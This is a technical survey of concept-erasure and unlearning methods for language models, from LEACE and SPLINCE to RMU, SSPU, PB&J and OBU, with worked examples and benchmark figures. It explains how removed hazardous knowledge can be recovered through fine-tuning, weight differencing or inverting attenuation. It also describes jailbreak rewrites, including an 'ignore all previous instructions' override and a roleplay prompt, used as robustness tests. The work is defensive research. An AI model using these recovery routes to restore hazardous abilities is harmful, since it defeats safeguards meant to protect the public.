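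Real activations rarely meet these conditions because their coordinates are correlated and some vary far more than others. The recipe still equalises the class means, but it changes the activations more than necessary. The experiments in *MidSteer* give some idea of how much this can matter, although they mostly concern replacing one concept with another, which subtracts more than the whole concept part and moves the activation to the opposite side.

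In one experiment, Gaintseva and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat helpful instead of toxic, and scored how well it still handled four unrelated concepts, such as mathematics and sarcasm. At five times the strength of an erasure, plain steering lowered that score from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, while steering with LEACE's whitening kept it at 8.47. Steering with whitening reduced toxicity only from 0.371 to 0.346, but plain steering did not reduce it at all. The difference in side effects would probably be smaller at ordinary strength, because both methods left the unrelated concepts nearly untouched at three times the strength of an erasure.

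### How LEACE performed

*LEACE* tested the method on BERT's activations for short biographies, the same kind of data used to compare INLP and R-LACE. After the edit, logistic regression could not predict gender better than chance. Computing the edit was about a hundred times faster than R-LACE's search.

The edit reduced the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Before the edit, the classifier was better at recognising some professions in men and others in women, and a measure of that gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. This is compatible with the theorem, because the gap compares men and women within a profession, while LEACE equalises their average activations only over the whole dataset.

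The second experiment removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from large language models. The researchers applied an eraser at the input to every layer and fitted each one to activations that the earlier erasers had changed, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They compared this with SAL, an earlier method that also uses the covariance between activations and labels but does not whiten the activations or restore their mean. The table shows the bits each model needed per byte of text, where a lower number means better prediction. The last column is for a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token.

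| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in every model. This supports making the smallest edit, but the comparison cannot separate the benefit of whitening from that of restoring the mean. Removing random directions did almost nothing, but this is a weak control with so few directions.

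LEACE still did severe damage, leaving Pythia 12B worse at predicting text than a table of token frequencies. Some loss was inevitable because language models rely on grammar to predict text, but even the smallest edit that removes a concept may be large, and small edits at dozens of layers can add up.

### Oracle LEACE

LEACE has to estimate from the activation itself how much of the concept to subtract. If the label of every text is available when the edit is applied, a still smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a post from the non-profit laboratory behind LEACE, derives it:

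r(h, z) = h − Cov(h, z) Var(z)⁻¹ (z − p)

Oracle LEACE predicts each activation from its label, subtracts the prediction, and adds back the overall average. For a yes-or-no label with equally large groups, it subtracts half of w from every activation with the concept and adds half of w to every activation without it. Its mean squared change in the noisy example is 2, compared with 3.6 for LEACE. In the four-activation example the two edits are identical, because x₁ − x₂ gives the label exactly.

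A drawback of Oracle LEACE is that its edit depends on the label, so it can write the label into the activation in a form that linear probes miss. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1, and is 1 for 75% of the texts with the concept and 25% of those without it. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.25 from the first group and adds 0.25 to the second. The texts with the concept now have the values −0.25 and 0.75, and the others have 0.25 and 1.25. Both groups average 0.5, so a linear probe has nothing to use, but the exact value now identifies the group every time, whereas the best possible guess before the edit was right 75% of the time.

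In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on data edited with oracle LEACE were often better at extracting the concept than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends the oracle version mainly for studying a frozen model, which cannot learn to use the label information that the edit adds. Ordinary LEACE cannot add such information because its output depends only on the activation.

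A deployed language model has no label for whether a user's question is hazardous. EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* covers an intermediate case, in which the edit can be any function of the activation, including a nonlinear one, but cannot use the label.

### Protecting a chosen task with SPLINCE

LEACE minimises the total change to the activation, so it does not specially protect any particular ability. In *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations*, for example, Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase signs of how each recording of brain activity was made. The AUROC of an existing classifier for the actual task fell from 0.753 to 0.656, while the recording setup remained almost as easy to identify as before.

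If researchers know which task they want to protect, they can build it into the optimisation. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, do this with a method called SPLINCE. For a concept label z and a task label y, it finds the smallest edit that satisfies two conditions:

Cov(r(h), z) = 0 and Cov(r(h), y) = Cov(h, y)

The matrix that does this must send the direction Cov(h, z) to zero and leave the direction Cov(h, y) unchanged. In the four-activation example, let the task label y be +1 if the concept is present and x₂ = 1, and −1 if the concept is absent and x₂ = −1. Otherwise, a coin toss determines y. The covariance of (x₁, x₂) with y is then (1, 0.5). Orthogonal projection changes it to (0, 0.5) and LEACE to (0.5, 0.5). SPLINCE maps each activation to (2x₂, x₂), which keeps the covariance at (1, 0.5). Its mean squared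 change to the activations is 2, twice that of LEACE.

SPLINCE preserves the covariance here but no additional information, because its output is still a function of x₂ alone, as with the other two methods. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections delete the same directions, refitting the last linear layer without regularisation gives the same predictions for both. SPLINCE can help when the last layer stays fixed, or when its training penalises large weights. The later layers of an edited language model are normally fixed, so this limitation matters less for unlearning than for training a new classifier.

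Preserving a task while removing a concept is harder when their directions are similar. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two directions of length one, u for the ability to keep and v for the one to remove, with uᵀv = ρ. Projecting out v leaves u with length √(1 − ρ²). A linear map that removes v and restores u completely must therefore stretch some vectors by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.7 at ρ = 0.8 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99, and any noise in the stretched direction grows by the same factor. If the directions are identical, no linear map can remove v and keep u.

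A correlation between the task and the concept causes a further conflict. Suppose 80% of hazardous texts and 20% of harmless ones are research papers, and we want to keep a coordinate that averages 1 on papers and −1 on everything else. If those averages held within both the hazardous and the harmless texts, the coordinate would average 0.6 on hazardous texts and −0.6 on harmless ones, revealing the concept. To equalise the two averages, an eraser must either give every text the same value or give hazardous texts lower values than harmless texts of the same kind. In the second case, a linear probe trained only on research papers could tell which are hazardous.

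He and colleagues prove that no edit avoids this choice when the two labels are associated. They tested LEACE on four image models with 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four models, the concept remained partly readable after erasure among images with the same task label. Their variant of LEACE equalises the averages within each task group but may leave the overall averages different. To check that hazardous biology has been erased, an auditor would need to train probes on biology questions alone as well as on a mixture of subjects.

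### Why attenuation is weaker in kind

Attenuation does less harm to nearby concepts than projection does. In the earlier example, projection shortened a harmless concept's vector by 40%, while attenuation at λ = 0.5 would shorten it by only 28%. But for any λ below 1, attenuation provides no linear guardedness, not even a weaker version of it.

Attenuation along a single direction u multiplies the activation by I − λuuᵀ. If λ is less than 1, this matrix has an inverse:

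(I − λuuᵀ)⁻¹ = I + λ/(1 − λ) · uuᵀ

At λ = 0.9, for instance, the inverse adds back nine times what remains along u. A linear probe can include this correction in its own weights. If the probe had weights θ before the attenuation, new weights of (I + λ/(1 − λ) · uuᵀ)θ give exactly the same score for every text, and therefore the same accuracy. Retraining the probe finds suitable weights without knowing λ. A partial LEACE edit, which subtracts only a fraction of the concept's part, can be undone in the same way, as can an edit with λ above 1, which reverses the sign of the component along u.

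The concept can therefore remain fully readable while the model's behaviour changes. Aimoldin and colleagues note that a partial correction of this kind preserves the information exactly but can still alter a fixed classifier's predictions. A language model's later layers are likewise fitted to the original scale, so attenuation might lower the model's score on hazardous questions without removing any knowledge. *Hidden not Deleted* gives an extreme case: a network's output for a concept shrinks to one seventeenth of its size, but its AUROC stays the same because multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change their order.

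An auditor can miss a concept that has only been attenuated if the probe's training penalises large weights. After attenuation at λ = 0.9, the probe needs weights ten times as large along u, and the penalty may prevent it from learning them. The concept then appears to have faded, although only its scale has changed. Rescaling the activations to equal variance in every direction before training the probe avoids this problem.

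Adding random noise after the attenuation does remove information. Suppose the two groups average 1 and −1 along u, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the best threshold classifies 84% of texts correctly. Attenuation at λ = 0.9 shrinks the averages to 0.1 and −0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.1, which leaves accuracy at 84%. If the developer then adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy falls to 54%. The same noise without attenuation would lower it only to 76%. The noise also has to stay the same when a text is repeated, because otherwise a tester can average the activations from 100 runs of the same text and get accuracy back up to 76%.

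## Building the removal into the model

The formulas for projection and LEACE define a change to an activation, which a developer still has to build into the model. The developer can add the projection as an extra step in the code that runs the model, multiply it into the weights, or train the model until its activations on forget texts no longer have a component in the concept subspace.

| Route | Formula | Cost | Who can undo it |
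|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time projection | h′ = h − UUᵀh | 2dk multiplications per token at each edited layer | Anyone who runs the model on their own computer, by leaving the step out |
| Weight edit | W′ = W − WUUᵀ or W′ = W − UUᵀW | One calculation per edited matrix, nothing afterwards | Anyone with the original weights, or anyone who can train the model further |
| Training | Minimise the distance to a target on forget texts, plus a penalty for changes on retain texts | Usually minutes of training for a small model, plus tuning | Anyone who can train the model further |

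### Projecting activations at run time

A projection takes 2dk multiplications per token, where d is the number of values in an activation and k is the number of directions in U. For ten directions in Mistral-7B, that is 81,920 at one layer, or 2.6 million across all 32 layers. The model itself needs about 7 billion, so the extra computation is negligible.

A developer can also change a run-time edit at any time, or apply it only to some queries. *Shadow Unlearning* (2026) uses this kind of edit to delete personal data. It finds the principal components of the activations on forget texts and neutralises them while the model runs. It also trains a small network to map between the activations for a text and those for its anonymised version, so the developer can work from anonymised data.

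Users of a hosted model cannot switch the projection off, because the developer controls the code that applies it. But if the developer publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets the original model.

Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature is another run-time edit. It adds a multiple of the feature's decoder vector v to every activation:

h′ = h + αv

A negative α pushes activations away from the feature. Unlike projection, this shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the feature it contains. It also destroys no information, because subtracting αv from the result gives back h.

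### Multiplying the projection into the weights

Write Q = I − UUᵀ for the matrix that projects out the subspace. If a layer multiplies the projected activation by a weight matrix W, the result is

W(Qh) = (WQ)h

A developer can therefore drop the run-time step and replace W with WQ, which equals W − WUUᵀ. In the earlier example, u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and projection turns h = (2, 1, 5) into (0.8, −0.6, 5). If W has the single row (1, 0, 0), the layer's output after projection is 0.8. The edited row is (1, 0, 0) − 0.6u = (0.64, −0.48, 0), and multiplying it by the original h gives the same output, 1.28 − 0.48 = 0.8.

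Most language models rescale each activation to a standard size before multiplying it by W. If the run-time projection comes before this rescaling, it shortens the activation, and the rescaling then stretches it back. In the example, projection reduces the length from 5.48 to 5.10, so the run-time version gives an output about 7% larger than the weight edit does. The two agree exactly only if the run-time projection comes after the rescaling.

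The developer can avoid this problem by editing the matrices whose outputs go into the residual stream. Suppose a run-time projection follows every addition to the stream. If h is the activation before a layer and f(h) is what the layer adds, the new activation is

Q(h + f(h)) = Qh + Qf(h) = h + Qf(h)

The last step works because an earlier projection has already removed the concept from h, so a second one changes nothing. The layer computes f(h) as Wa, where a is an intermediate vector and W is the layer's output matrix. Replacing W with QW = W − UUᵀW therefore has the same effect as the run-time projection. In Mistral-7B, each of the 32 layers adds to the stream twice, so the developer must edit 64 output matrices plus the table that turns tokens into vectors. The edited model then gives the same outputs as the model with run-time projection for every input, apart from rounding, so any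 prompt that recovers the ability from one also recovers it from the other.

This result requires the same full projection after every addition, so it does not hold for a projection at a single layer. Suppose the activation is (2, 1, 5), whose extent along u is 2, and a layer adds (1, 0.5, 0), whose extent is 1. A run-time projection after the layer reduces the total of 3 to zero. Editing only that layer's output matrix removes the 1 and leaves the 2. Using a different subspace at each layer causes a similar mismatch, because an activation with no part in one subspace may still have a part in the next.

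Attenuation also breaks the equivalence, because repeated attenuation compounds. With λ = 0.5, run-time attenuation at three successive points reduces the earliest contribution to one eighth, while edited output matrices only halve it. Input-side edits, which replace W with W − λWUUᵀ, still match run-time attenuation exactly if it is applied after the rescaling. A projection that switches on only for suspicious queries has no equivalent weight edit, because a fixed matrix applies the same transformation to every activation.

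*Class Unlearning via Depth Aware Removal of Forget Specific Directions* (2026) applies input-side edits to image classifiers. It averages the activations for the class to be forgotten, subtracts what the averages of the retained classes account for, and makes the next layer less sensitive to the remaining direction. The edits are small in early layers and larger in deep ones, depending on how well a probe separates the classes at each depth. An edit that only shrinks the layer's response is attenuation, so someone who knows the direction and how much the response was shrunk can reverse it.

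After a full projection, the edited matrix satisfies W′U = 0, so the file no longer contains WU, the numbers that determined the layer's response to the concept. Anyone with the edited model can still identify the removed directions, because every edited matrix maps them to zero. The directions alone aren't enough to reconstruct WU, but if the original model is public, W − W′ gives the whole edit. Many open models are modified versions of another open model, so this is a realistic way to reverse a weight edit.

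### RMU's loss

A projection affects harmless texts as well as hazardous ones. Training can instead make the change depend on the text. RMU, the method that researchers most often use for comparison, does this with a loss of two terms:

L = ‖h(x_f) − r‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is a forget text, x_r is a retain text, h is the activation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector r has a random direction and a chosen length. The first term pushes activations on forget texts towards r. The second term, weighted by α, keeps activations on retain texts close to their original values.

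If the first term reached zero with a single fixed r, every forget text would have the same activation at that layer, and later layers could not distinguish one virus from another. This would remove far more information than projecting out any concept subspace, but only for texts that the edited layers process like the forget set. To satisfy both terms, the model has to distinguish forget texts from retain texts. A prompt might therefore recover an ability by making a hazardous question look like a retain text. This would not work against a projection applied to every text.

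McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, measured RMU's effect on the model Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 64.3% to 30.4% for biology and from 44.7% to 27.1% for cybersecurity. MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 57.5%, and MT-Bench from 7.2 to 6.7 out of 10. They also compared the model's outputs before and after RMU on 30,000 everyday instructions. Most changed little, but a small group turned into gibberish, mainly texts that mentioned viruses, hacking or cybersecurity. One of the most affected requests was to summarise a passage about smallpox. This fits RMU's loss, which makes later layers receive unfamiliar activations but never trains them to respond sensibly.

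Further training easily reverses the change. McKinney and colleagues trained unlearned models for 200 steps of eight texts each, and the models regained nearly all of their biology score. Even training on Wikipedia text was enough to reverse RMU. Their own method, K-FADE, calculates a weight change that disturbs the retain set as little as possible. It resisted training on Wikipedia text better than RMU did, but not training on biology papers.

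A company that lets customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights has a partial remedy. It can save the difference between the unlearned weights and the original ones, then add that difference again after the customer's training. McKinney and colleagues found that this lowered the hazardous score again, most of all for K-FADE. With a folded projection, the company could multiply the fine-tuned matrices by Q again. That would completely remove their component in the chosen subspace, although the training might have put the ability outside it.

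### SSPU

RMU's random vector has no particular relation to the forget topic. SSPU, short for SAE-guided subspace projection unlearning, uses sparse autoencoder features to choose the target and restrict the weight changes. Wang and colleagues start by selecting a relevant group of features, using Muhamed and colleagues' forget and retain scores, and an irrelevant group, which consists of the features with the lowest forget scores.

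For cybersecurity, the relevant features include terms for cyber threats, data encryption and software vulnerabilities. The irrelevant ones include the name Jones, descriptions of food and references to churches. A QR decomposition of each group's decoder vectors gives the columns of a matrix, U_rel for the relevant features and U_irr for the irrelevant ones.

Training then repeats the following steps:

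1. Take a batch of forget texts and a batch of retain texts, and compute their activations.
2. Draw a random vector r and keep only the part in the irrelevant subspace, U_irrU_irrᵀr.
3. Scale that part to a fixed length γ. The result is the control vector c.
4. Compute the loss and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The loss has three terms:

L = ‖h(x_f) − c‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖² + λ_reg Σ ‖(I − U_relU_relᵀ)(p − p₀)‖²

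The first two terms are RMU's, with c in place of r. In the third, p is a weight matrix under training and p₀ is its original value. This term penalises the part of each weight change that lies outside the relevant subspace. Wang and colleagues set γ to 200, α to 50 and λ_reg to 0.0001, and trained for up to 500 batches. They changed only the up-projection matrices of layers 1 to 3, each of which takes an activation as its input.

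If the third term reached zero, the change to each matrix would have the form BU_relᵀ for some matrix B, and its effect on an activation h would be B(U_relᵀh). The change in the layer's response would then depend only on the activation's component in the relevant subspace, and the response to an activation with no such component would stay the same. A folded projection also has this form, with B = −WU_rel. SSPU therefore allows a broader set of edits than projection, and training determines which one is made.

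This protection is weak in practice. The third term only discourages changes outside the relevant subspace, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee that unrelated abilities survive. The relevant subspace can also take up as much as 44% of the activation space, so an ordinary activation probably has a large component in it.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* takes the opposite approach. The method finds the directions that carry common, general representations and removes them before calculating the weight changes, so that training acts on what is specific to the unwanted facts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports that CIR lowered post-attack accuracy 30 times as much as circuit breakers did on hazardous biology, and 6 times as much on cybersecurity. Such ratios can be large because the comparison method hardly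 lowers accuracy.

The control vector is also less selective than it seems. Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as orthogonal to every relevant direction, but running a separate QR decomposition on each group does not ensure this. If each subspace had 44% of the space's dimensions and the two were randomly oriented, a vector in one would have, on average, 44% of its squared length in the other.

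Drawing a new r for each batch is a further problem. Since r and −r are equally likely, the control vectors average to zero, and ‖h − c‖² averages ‖h‖² + γ² over all draws. On average, the first term therefore pulls activations on forget texts towards zero, whichever subspace c comes from. The subspace affects only the random variation around that pull. Keeping one r throughout training would give the activations a fixed target in the irrelevant subspace.

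### How SSPU compared with other methods

Wang and colleagues tested SSPU on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, with cybersecurity as the forget topic and WikiText as the retain set. They compared it with RMU, SAE steering and two methods that train on the model's outputs, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO). Both make the forget texts less probable, but NPO uses a loss that levels off. All the trained methods changed the same matrices. SAE steering used one feature, for terms related to cyber threats. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All scores are percentages.

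| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.1 | 50.9 | 46.4 | 0.8 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 52.4 | 41.6 | 0.8 |
| RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| SAE steering, α = −200 | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SAE steering, α = −500 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 |

SSPU reduced the cybersecurity score to chance, with a small loss in the model's other abilities. Guessing on all 1,987 questions would usually give a score between about 23% and 27%. SSPU's score is within that range, and RMU's is just outside it. The original model scored only 12.6 points above chance, which left little room for either method to outperform the other.

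Wang and colleagues also say that SSPU improved average utility over RMU by 2.88%. The scores in the table average 48.7 for SSPU and 47.6 for RMU, a gain of 1.1 points, and SSPU did slightly worse on MMLU. These results come from one model, one topic and one random seed, so they are better evidence that this general kind of training works than that SSPU's subspaces improve on a random target.

SAE steering failed for a different reason. At the stronger setting, it matched RMU on cybersecurity but left the model generally incapable, with an MMLU score also at chance and no mathematics problems solved. A constant push at layer 3 affects every token on every subject, which may explain much of the damage.

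They then rewrote each cybersecurity question in four ways:

- Obfuscation presents the question as a hypothetical, asking how someone might proceed.
- Roleplay asks the model to pretend to be a cybersecurity professor who is helping a student to cheat.
- Instruction override tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and policies.
- Narrative places the question in a short story.

SSPU scored at most 25% on all four sets, while SAE steering scored between 33% and 42%. Wang and colleagues report that SSPU had an advantage of 13.59 points over SAE steering and 2.83 points over RMU. On the ordinary questions, SSPU was already 3.22 points below RMU. Rewording the questions therefore did not widen the gap between SSPU and RMU, and the test provides no evidence that SSPU resists prompts better than RMU does.

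The rise for SAE steering looks like prompted recovery, but the rewriting may have made some questions easier, since the top of the range is above the 37.6% that the original model scored on the ordinary questions. A comparison of three unlearned models cannot rule this out. Testing the original model on the rewritten questions would show whether they are easier.

Adding αv after a layer is the same as adding αv to the constant term, or bias, of that layer's output. A developer could therefore write steering into the weights without changing a single answer, and the same prompts would still work against it. This suggests that Wang and colleagues are wrong to argue that steering is vulnerable because it leaves the weights unchanged. Any difference in how steering and SSPU respond to prompts must come from what they do to the activations.

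The rewritten questions are also an easy test for RMU and SSPU. Jailbreaks of this kind aim to make a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse, but these two methods disrupt the model's activations instead of teaching it to refuse. In Wang and colleagues' examples, all four versions keep the question's technical wording, which is probably what the edited layers respond to.

### Learning the projections with PB&J

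The direction-finding methods mostly look for where a concept can be read, although the model may not use those directions. PullBack & proJect (PB&J) chooses projections by their effect on the model's performance. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) traces PB&J to an appendix, "Unlearning with Projections", in the 2025 workshop version of McKinney and colleagues' paper. The 2026 version of that paper is about K-FADE and compares it with other methods.

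Che and colleagues describe PB&J in one sentence, as a method that learns projections in activation space that harm performance on the forget set as much as possible while changing the model's outputs on a broad range of retain texts as little as possible. They applied it to layers 3 to 6 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct over eight iterations, with one projection per iteration. They measured performance on the forget set with the margin, which McKinney and colleagues define as the score of the correct token minus a combined score for all the others. PB&J probably uses the same definition. The margin keeps growing as the model becomes more confident, whereas the usual training loss flattens out.

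PB&J removed less than RMU but did less damage. It lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 70% to 31%, while MMLU fell only from 64% to 63% and MT-Bench stayed at 7.8 out of 10. RMU lowered the biology score to 26%, but MMLU fell to 59% and MT-Bench to 6.8.

Che and colleagues combine these results into one number. They take the drop on WMDP, subtract the average drop on general tests, and divide by the drop that would bring WMDP to chance. A perfect method would score 1. PB&J scored 0.85 and RMU 0.84, so the better choice depends on how much general ability a developer would give up to bring WMDP a few points closer to chance.

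Changing the prompt barely affected PB&J's score, as Jang and colleagues also found. But the best of six tampering attacks raised it to 64%, compared with 57% for RMU. Anyone with the weights could therefore easily recover most of the ability that PB&J was meant to remove.

### Moving prompts towards "I don't know"

RMU and SSPU move activations to places where the model tends to produce nonsense. *Less is More* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Geometric Unlearning, a method designed mainly for personal data, which instead moves activations to where the model already expresses uncertainty. The developer needs only the name of the person the model should forget, not the original training texts.

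The method begins with a small set of prompts that reliably lead the model to refuse or say it isn't sure. It records their activations at chosen layers and computes their average μ. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions along which these activations vary most, and those directions span the "safe" subspace. Next, the developer generates prompts that mention the person in many contexts. For each one, the method averages the activations in a short window of tokens around the name and subtracts μ. Call the result z, and split it into the part inside the safe subspace, z_in, and the part outside, z_out. The unlearning loss is

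L = ‖z‖² + 2‖z_out‖²/‖z‖²

The first term pulls the activation towards the average of the safe prompts. The second penalises the share of z that points out of the safe subspace. If z_in has length 3 and z_out has length 4, that share is 16/25 and the term equals 1.28. Unlike projection, this term acts on the part outside the chosen subspace. Two more terms keep the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy, one on tokens outside the window and the other on prompts about different people, including some with similar names.

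Tan and colleagues tested the method on ToFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 10% of the data, its answers about that data had almost no overlap with the correct ones, at 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its general utility fell only from 0.623 to 0.598. RMU produced a similar overlap of 0.097, but utility fell to 0.030. The new method took about 46 minutes, including 12 to generate prompts, while RMU took less than 3.

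Geometric Unlearning did less well on extraction strength, which estimates how easily someone could draw the forgotten text out of the model. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 0.172, the worst of seven methods, while the others ranged from 0.032 to 0.099. The model rarely gave the correct answer when asked, yet the text was the easiest to extract, as one would expect if the method had suppressed the text rather than removed it.

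The choice of layer supports the same conclusion. When Tan and colleagues trained the first or middle layers of the smaller model, extraction strength stayed near 0.5 even after 40 rounds of training. Training the last two layers lowered it to 0.172. They chose late layers because these affect the output most directly, but an edit there can leave the facts intact in earlier layers. SSPU, by contrast, changes layers 1 to 3.

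The safe subspace can be small. Four directions captured about 60% of the variation among the safe prompts in the last two layers of Llama-2-7B, and 16 captured 98%, but using more than four did not consistently help. To check whether the generated prompts alone explained the results, Tan and colleagues gave the same prompts to the other methods. RMU's overlap with the correct answers was then 0.797, compared with 0.060 for Geometric Unlearning. This is evidence that the new loss contributed to the results, although RMU's designers intended it for real documents about the topic.

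The method learns to react to a name, and Tan and colleagues warn that it may work less well on aliases, other languages and indirect mentions. For example, a question that identifies the person by birthplace and profession might not trigger the change.

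## A worked removal and its cost to nearby knowledge

Removing a subject is most likely to damage the knowledge closest to it. A model that can no longer help attackers break into a network may also become worse at helping the network's administrator, and MMLU can fail to detect the decline. RMU barely changed Zephyr-7B's MMLU score, but in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027), accuracy on safe questions close to hazardous biology fell from 98% to 47%.

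Isolated facts have the same problem. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the Challenger disaster, then asked it about the space shuttle, including the year of its first flight. Accuracy on such questions fell from 44% to between 0% and 16%, depending on the method, although five of the six methods left accuracy on general knowledge within two points of its original 86%. Retained knowledge also depended heavily on the training data. A simple method that raises the loss on forget texts and lowers it on retain texts kept 45.2% accuracy across all the retained questions when the data included questions from just outside the forgotten topic, compared with 23.8% on an older dataset. The unedited model scored 51.1%.

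Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU), which Ronchetti introduced in October 2026, is meant to protect nearby knowledge by keeping every weight change out of the subspace that harmless questions occupy.

### Pairs of harmless and hazardous questions

OBU takes its harmless questions from a benchmark in *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026), which has 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts. Each pair uses one concept in a harmful and a harmless way. For example, one pair has a request for a script that steals user data and a question about how to protect such data. Kale and Harris took harmful prompts and answers from an existing dataset and had GPT-5 name the concept behind each prompt and write the harmless counterpart. They left out subjects that are dangerous even to ask about, such as bioterrorism, so the benchmark covers harms like fraud and disinformation but no catastrophic ones.

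Their own experiments suggest that the two uses are hard to separate. They fine-tuned several models on both halves of the pairs, then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. A grading model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and helpfulness, and a model's separation is its average helpfulness minus its average harmfulness. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RMU achieved the best separation of the four methods, at 0.31, but a model fine-tuned only on the harmless half reached 0.62. RMU's answers were both more harmful (0.21 against 0.05) and less helpful (0.52 against 0.67).

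The choice of model affected which concepts separated well more than the choice of method did. Automation was among the three best concepts for three of the four methods on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. Differences in writing style may also have helped the methods, because GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones.

Ronchetti used 2,595 pairs, 2,076 to build the edit and 519 to test it. Only the harmless half of the 2,076 pairs contributes to the protected subspace. The material to forget is 800 cybersecurity passages from WMDP's forget set. Kale and Harris report that only 302 of their pairs, or 12%, are labeled "cybersecurity", so OBU protects material that is only loosely related to what it removes.

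### How large the benign subspace is

OBU finds the benign subspace with the singular value decomposition rule described earlier, at a threshold of 95%. With the resulting directions as the columns of U_b, the matrix

P_b⊥ = I − U_bU_bᵀ

projects the benign subspace out of an activation. Each edited weight matrix has its own P_b⊥, calculated from the activations that enter that matrix.

An edit has little room if harmless questions fill most of the activation space. Ronchetti measured the share of dimensions taken up by the benign subspace, the part those questions use, in four open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. It averaged 8.0% in the last quarter of the layers and 11.7% in the first quarter. The edits target the last quarter, where they change the matrices that write each attention layer's output into the residual stream.

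That 8.0% comes from 100 calibration questions, and the benign subspace grows as questions are added. At layer 24 of Qwen3.5-4B's residual stream, which has 2,560 dimensions, ten questions gave 111 directions, 100 gave 429 and 500 gave 723. Ronchetti built the actual edits from all 2,076 questions, so they probably protected more than 8% of the space. A stricter threshold also makes the subspace much larger. With 500 questions and a 99% threshold, it occupied 59% of the residual stream, averaged over the layers and models measured.

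Ronchetti describes the result as a guarantee of zero change along the benign subspace. The guarantee holds only within that subspace, and harmless activations do not lie entirely inside it. The 95% threshold leaves out up to 5% of their average squared length, or about 22% of their length. A weight change that is large in the omitted directions can still alter harmless answers. The calibration activations also come only from the questions, and activations may point in other directions while the model writes an answer.

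Editing several layers adds another difficulty, since a change at one layer can alter the activations that reach the next. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) protects earlier removals from later ones in the same way, but the protection holds in general only to first order, meaning for very small weight changes. Exact protection requires, among other conditions, that every trainable parameter be a linear weight and that every update leave the protected directions alone at every layer.

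### The projected adapter

OBU has two versions. One trains an adapter, a small addition to a weight matrix W that consists of two thin matrices, A and B. Developers often fine-tune models this way because A and B have far fewer numbers than W. OBU projects the activation before it enters the adapter:

output = Wh + s·BA(P_b⊥h)

where s is a fixed scale. If h lies in the benign subspace, P_b⊥h is zero and the output stays at Wh. After training, the developer can fold the adapter into the weights as W′ = W + s·BAP_b⊥.

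Training makes the hazardous passages less probable. The adapter is trained to minimise −5 tanh(L/5), where L is the usual loss on a passage and rises as the passage becomes less probable. This expression levels off as L grows. Its slope is 86% of the slope under plain gradient ascent at L = 2 and 7% at L = 10, so training has little further effect on a passage that is already very improbable. Ronchetti used 100 updates and only the first 128 tokens of each passage. The loss has no term for retain texts, so only the projection protects harmless abilities.

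### Surgery and the overlap problem

The other version, closed-form surgery, needs no training. It applies singular value decomposition to activations from the hazardous passages and forms P_f, the projection onto their leading directions. Replacing W with W − WP_f, the weight edit described earlier, would also remove the response to any directions that harmless questions share. Surgery therefore inserts the benign projection:

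W′ = W − WP_fP_b⊥

A case with two numbers shows what this costs. Let the benign direction be b = (1, 0) and the hazardous direction f = (0.8, 0.6), both of length one. The edit treats each of them as follows:

1. P_b⊥ sets the first number to zero. It turns b into (0, 0), so surgery subtracts nothing and W′b = Wb.
2. It turns f into (0, 0.6), which is the part of f that b does not share.
3. P_f measures the extent of (0, 0.6) along f, which is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and returns 0.36f.
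4. Surgery subtracts W(0.36f) from Wf, so W′f = 0.64Wf.

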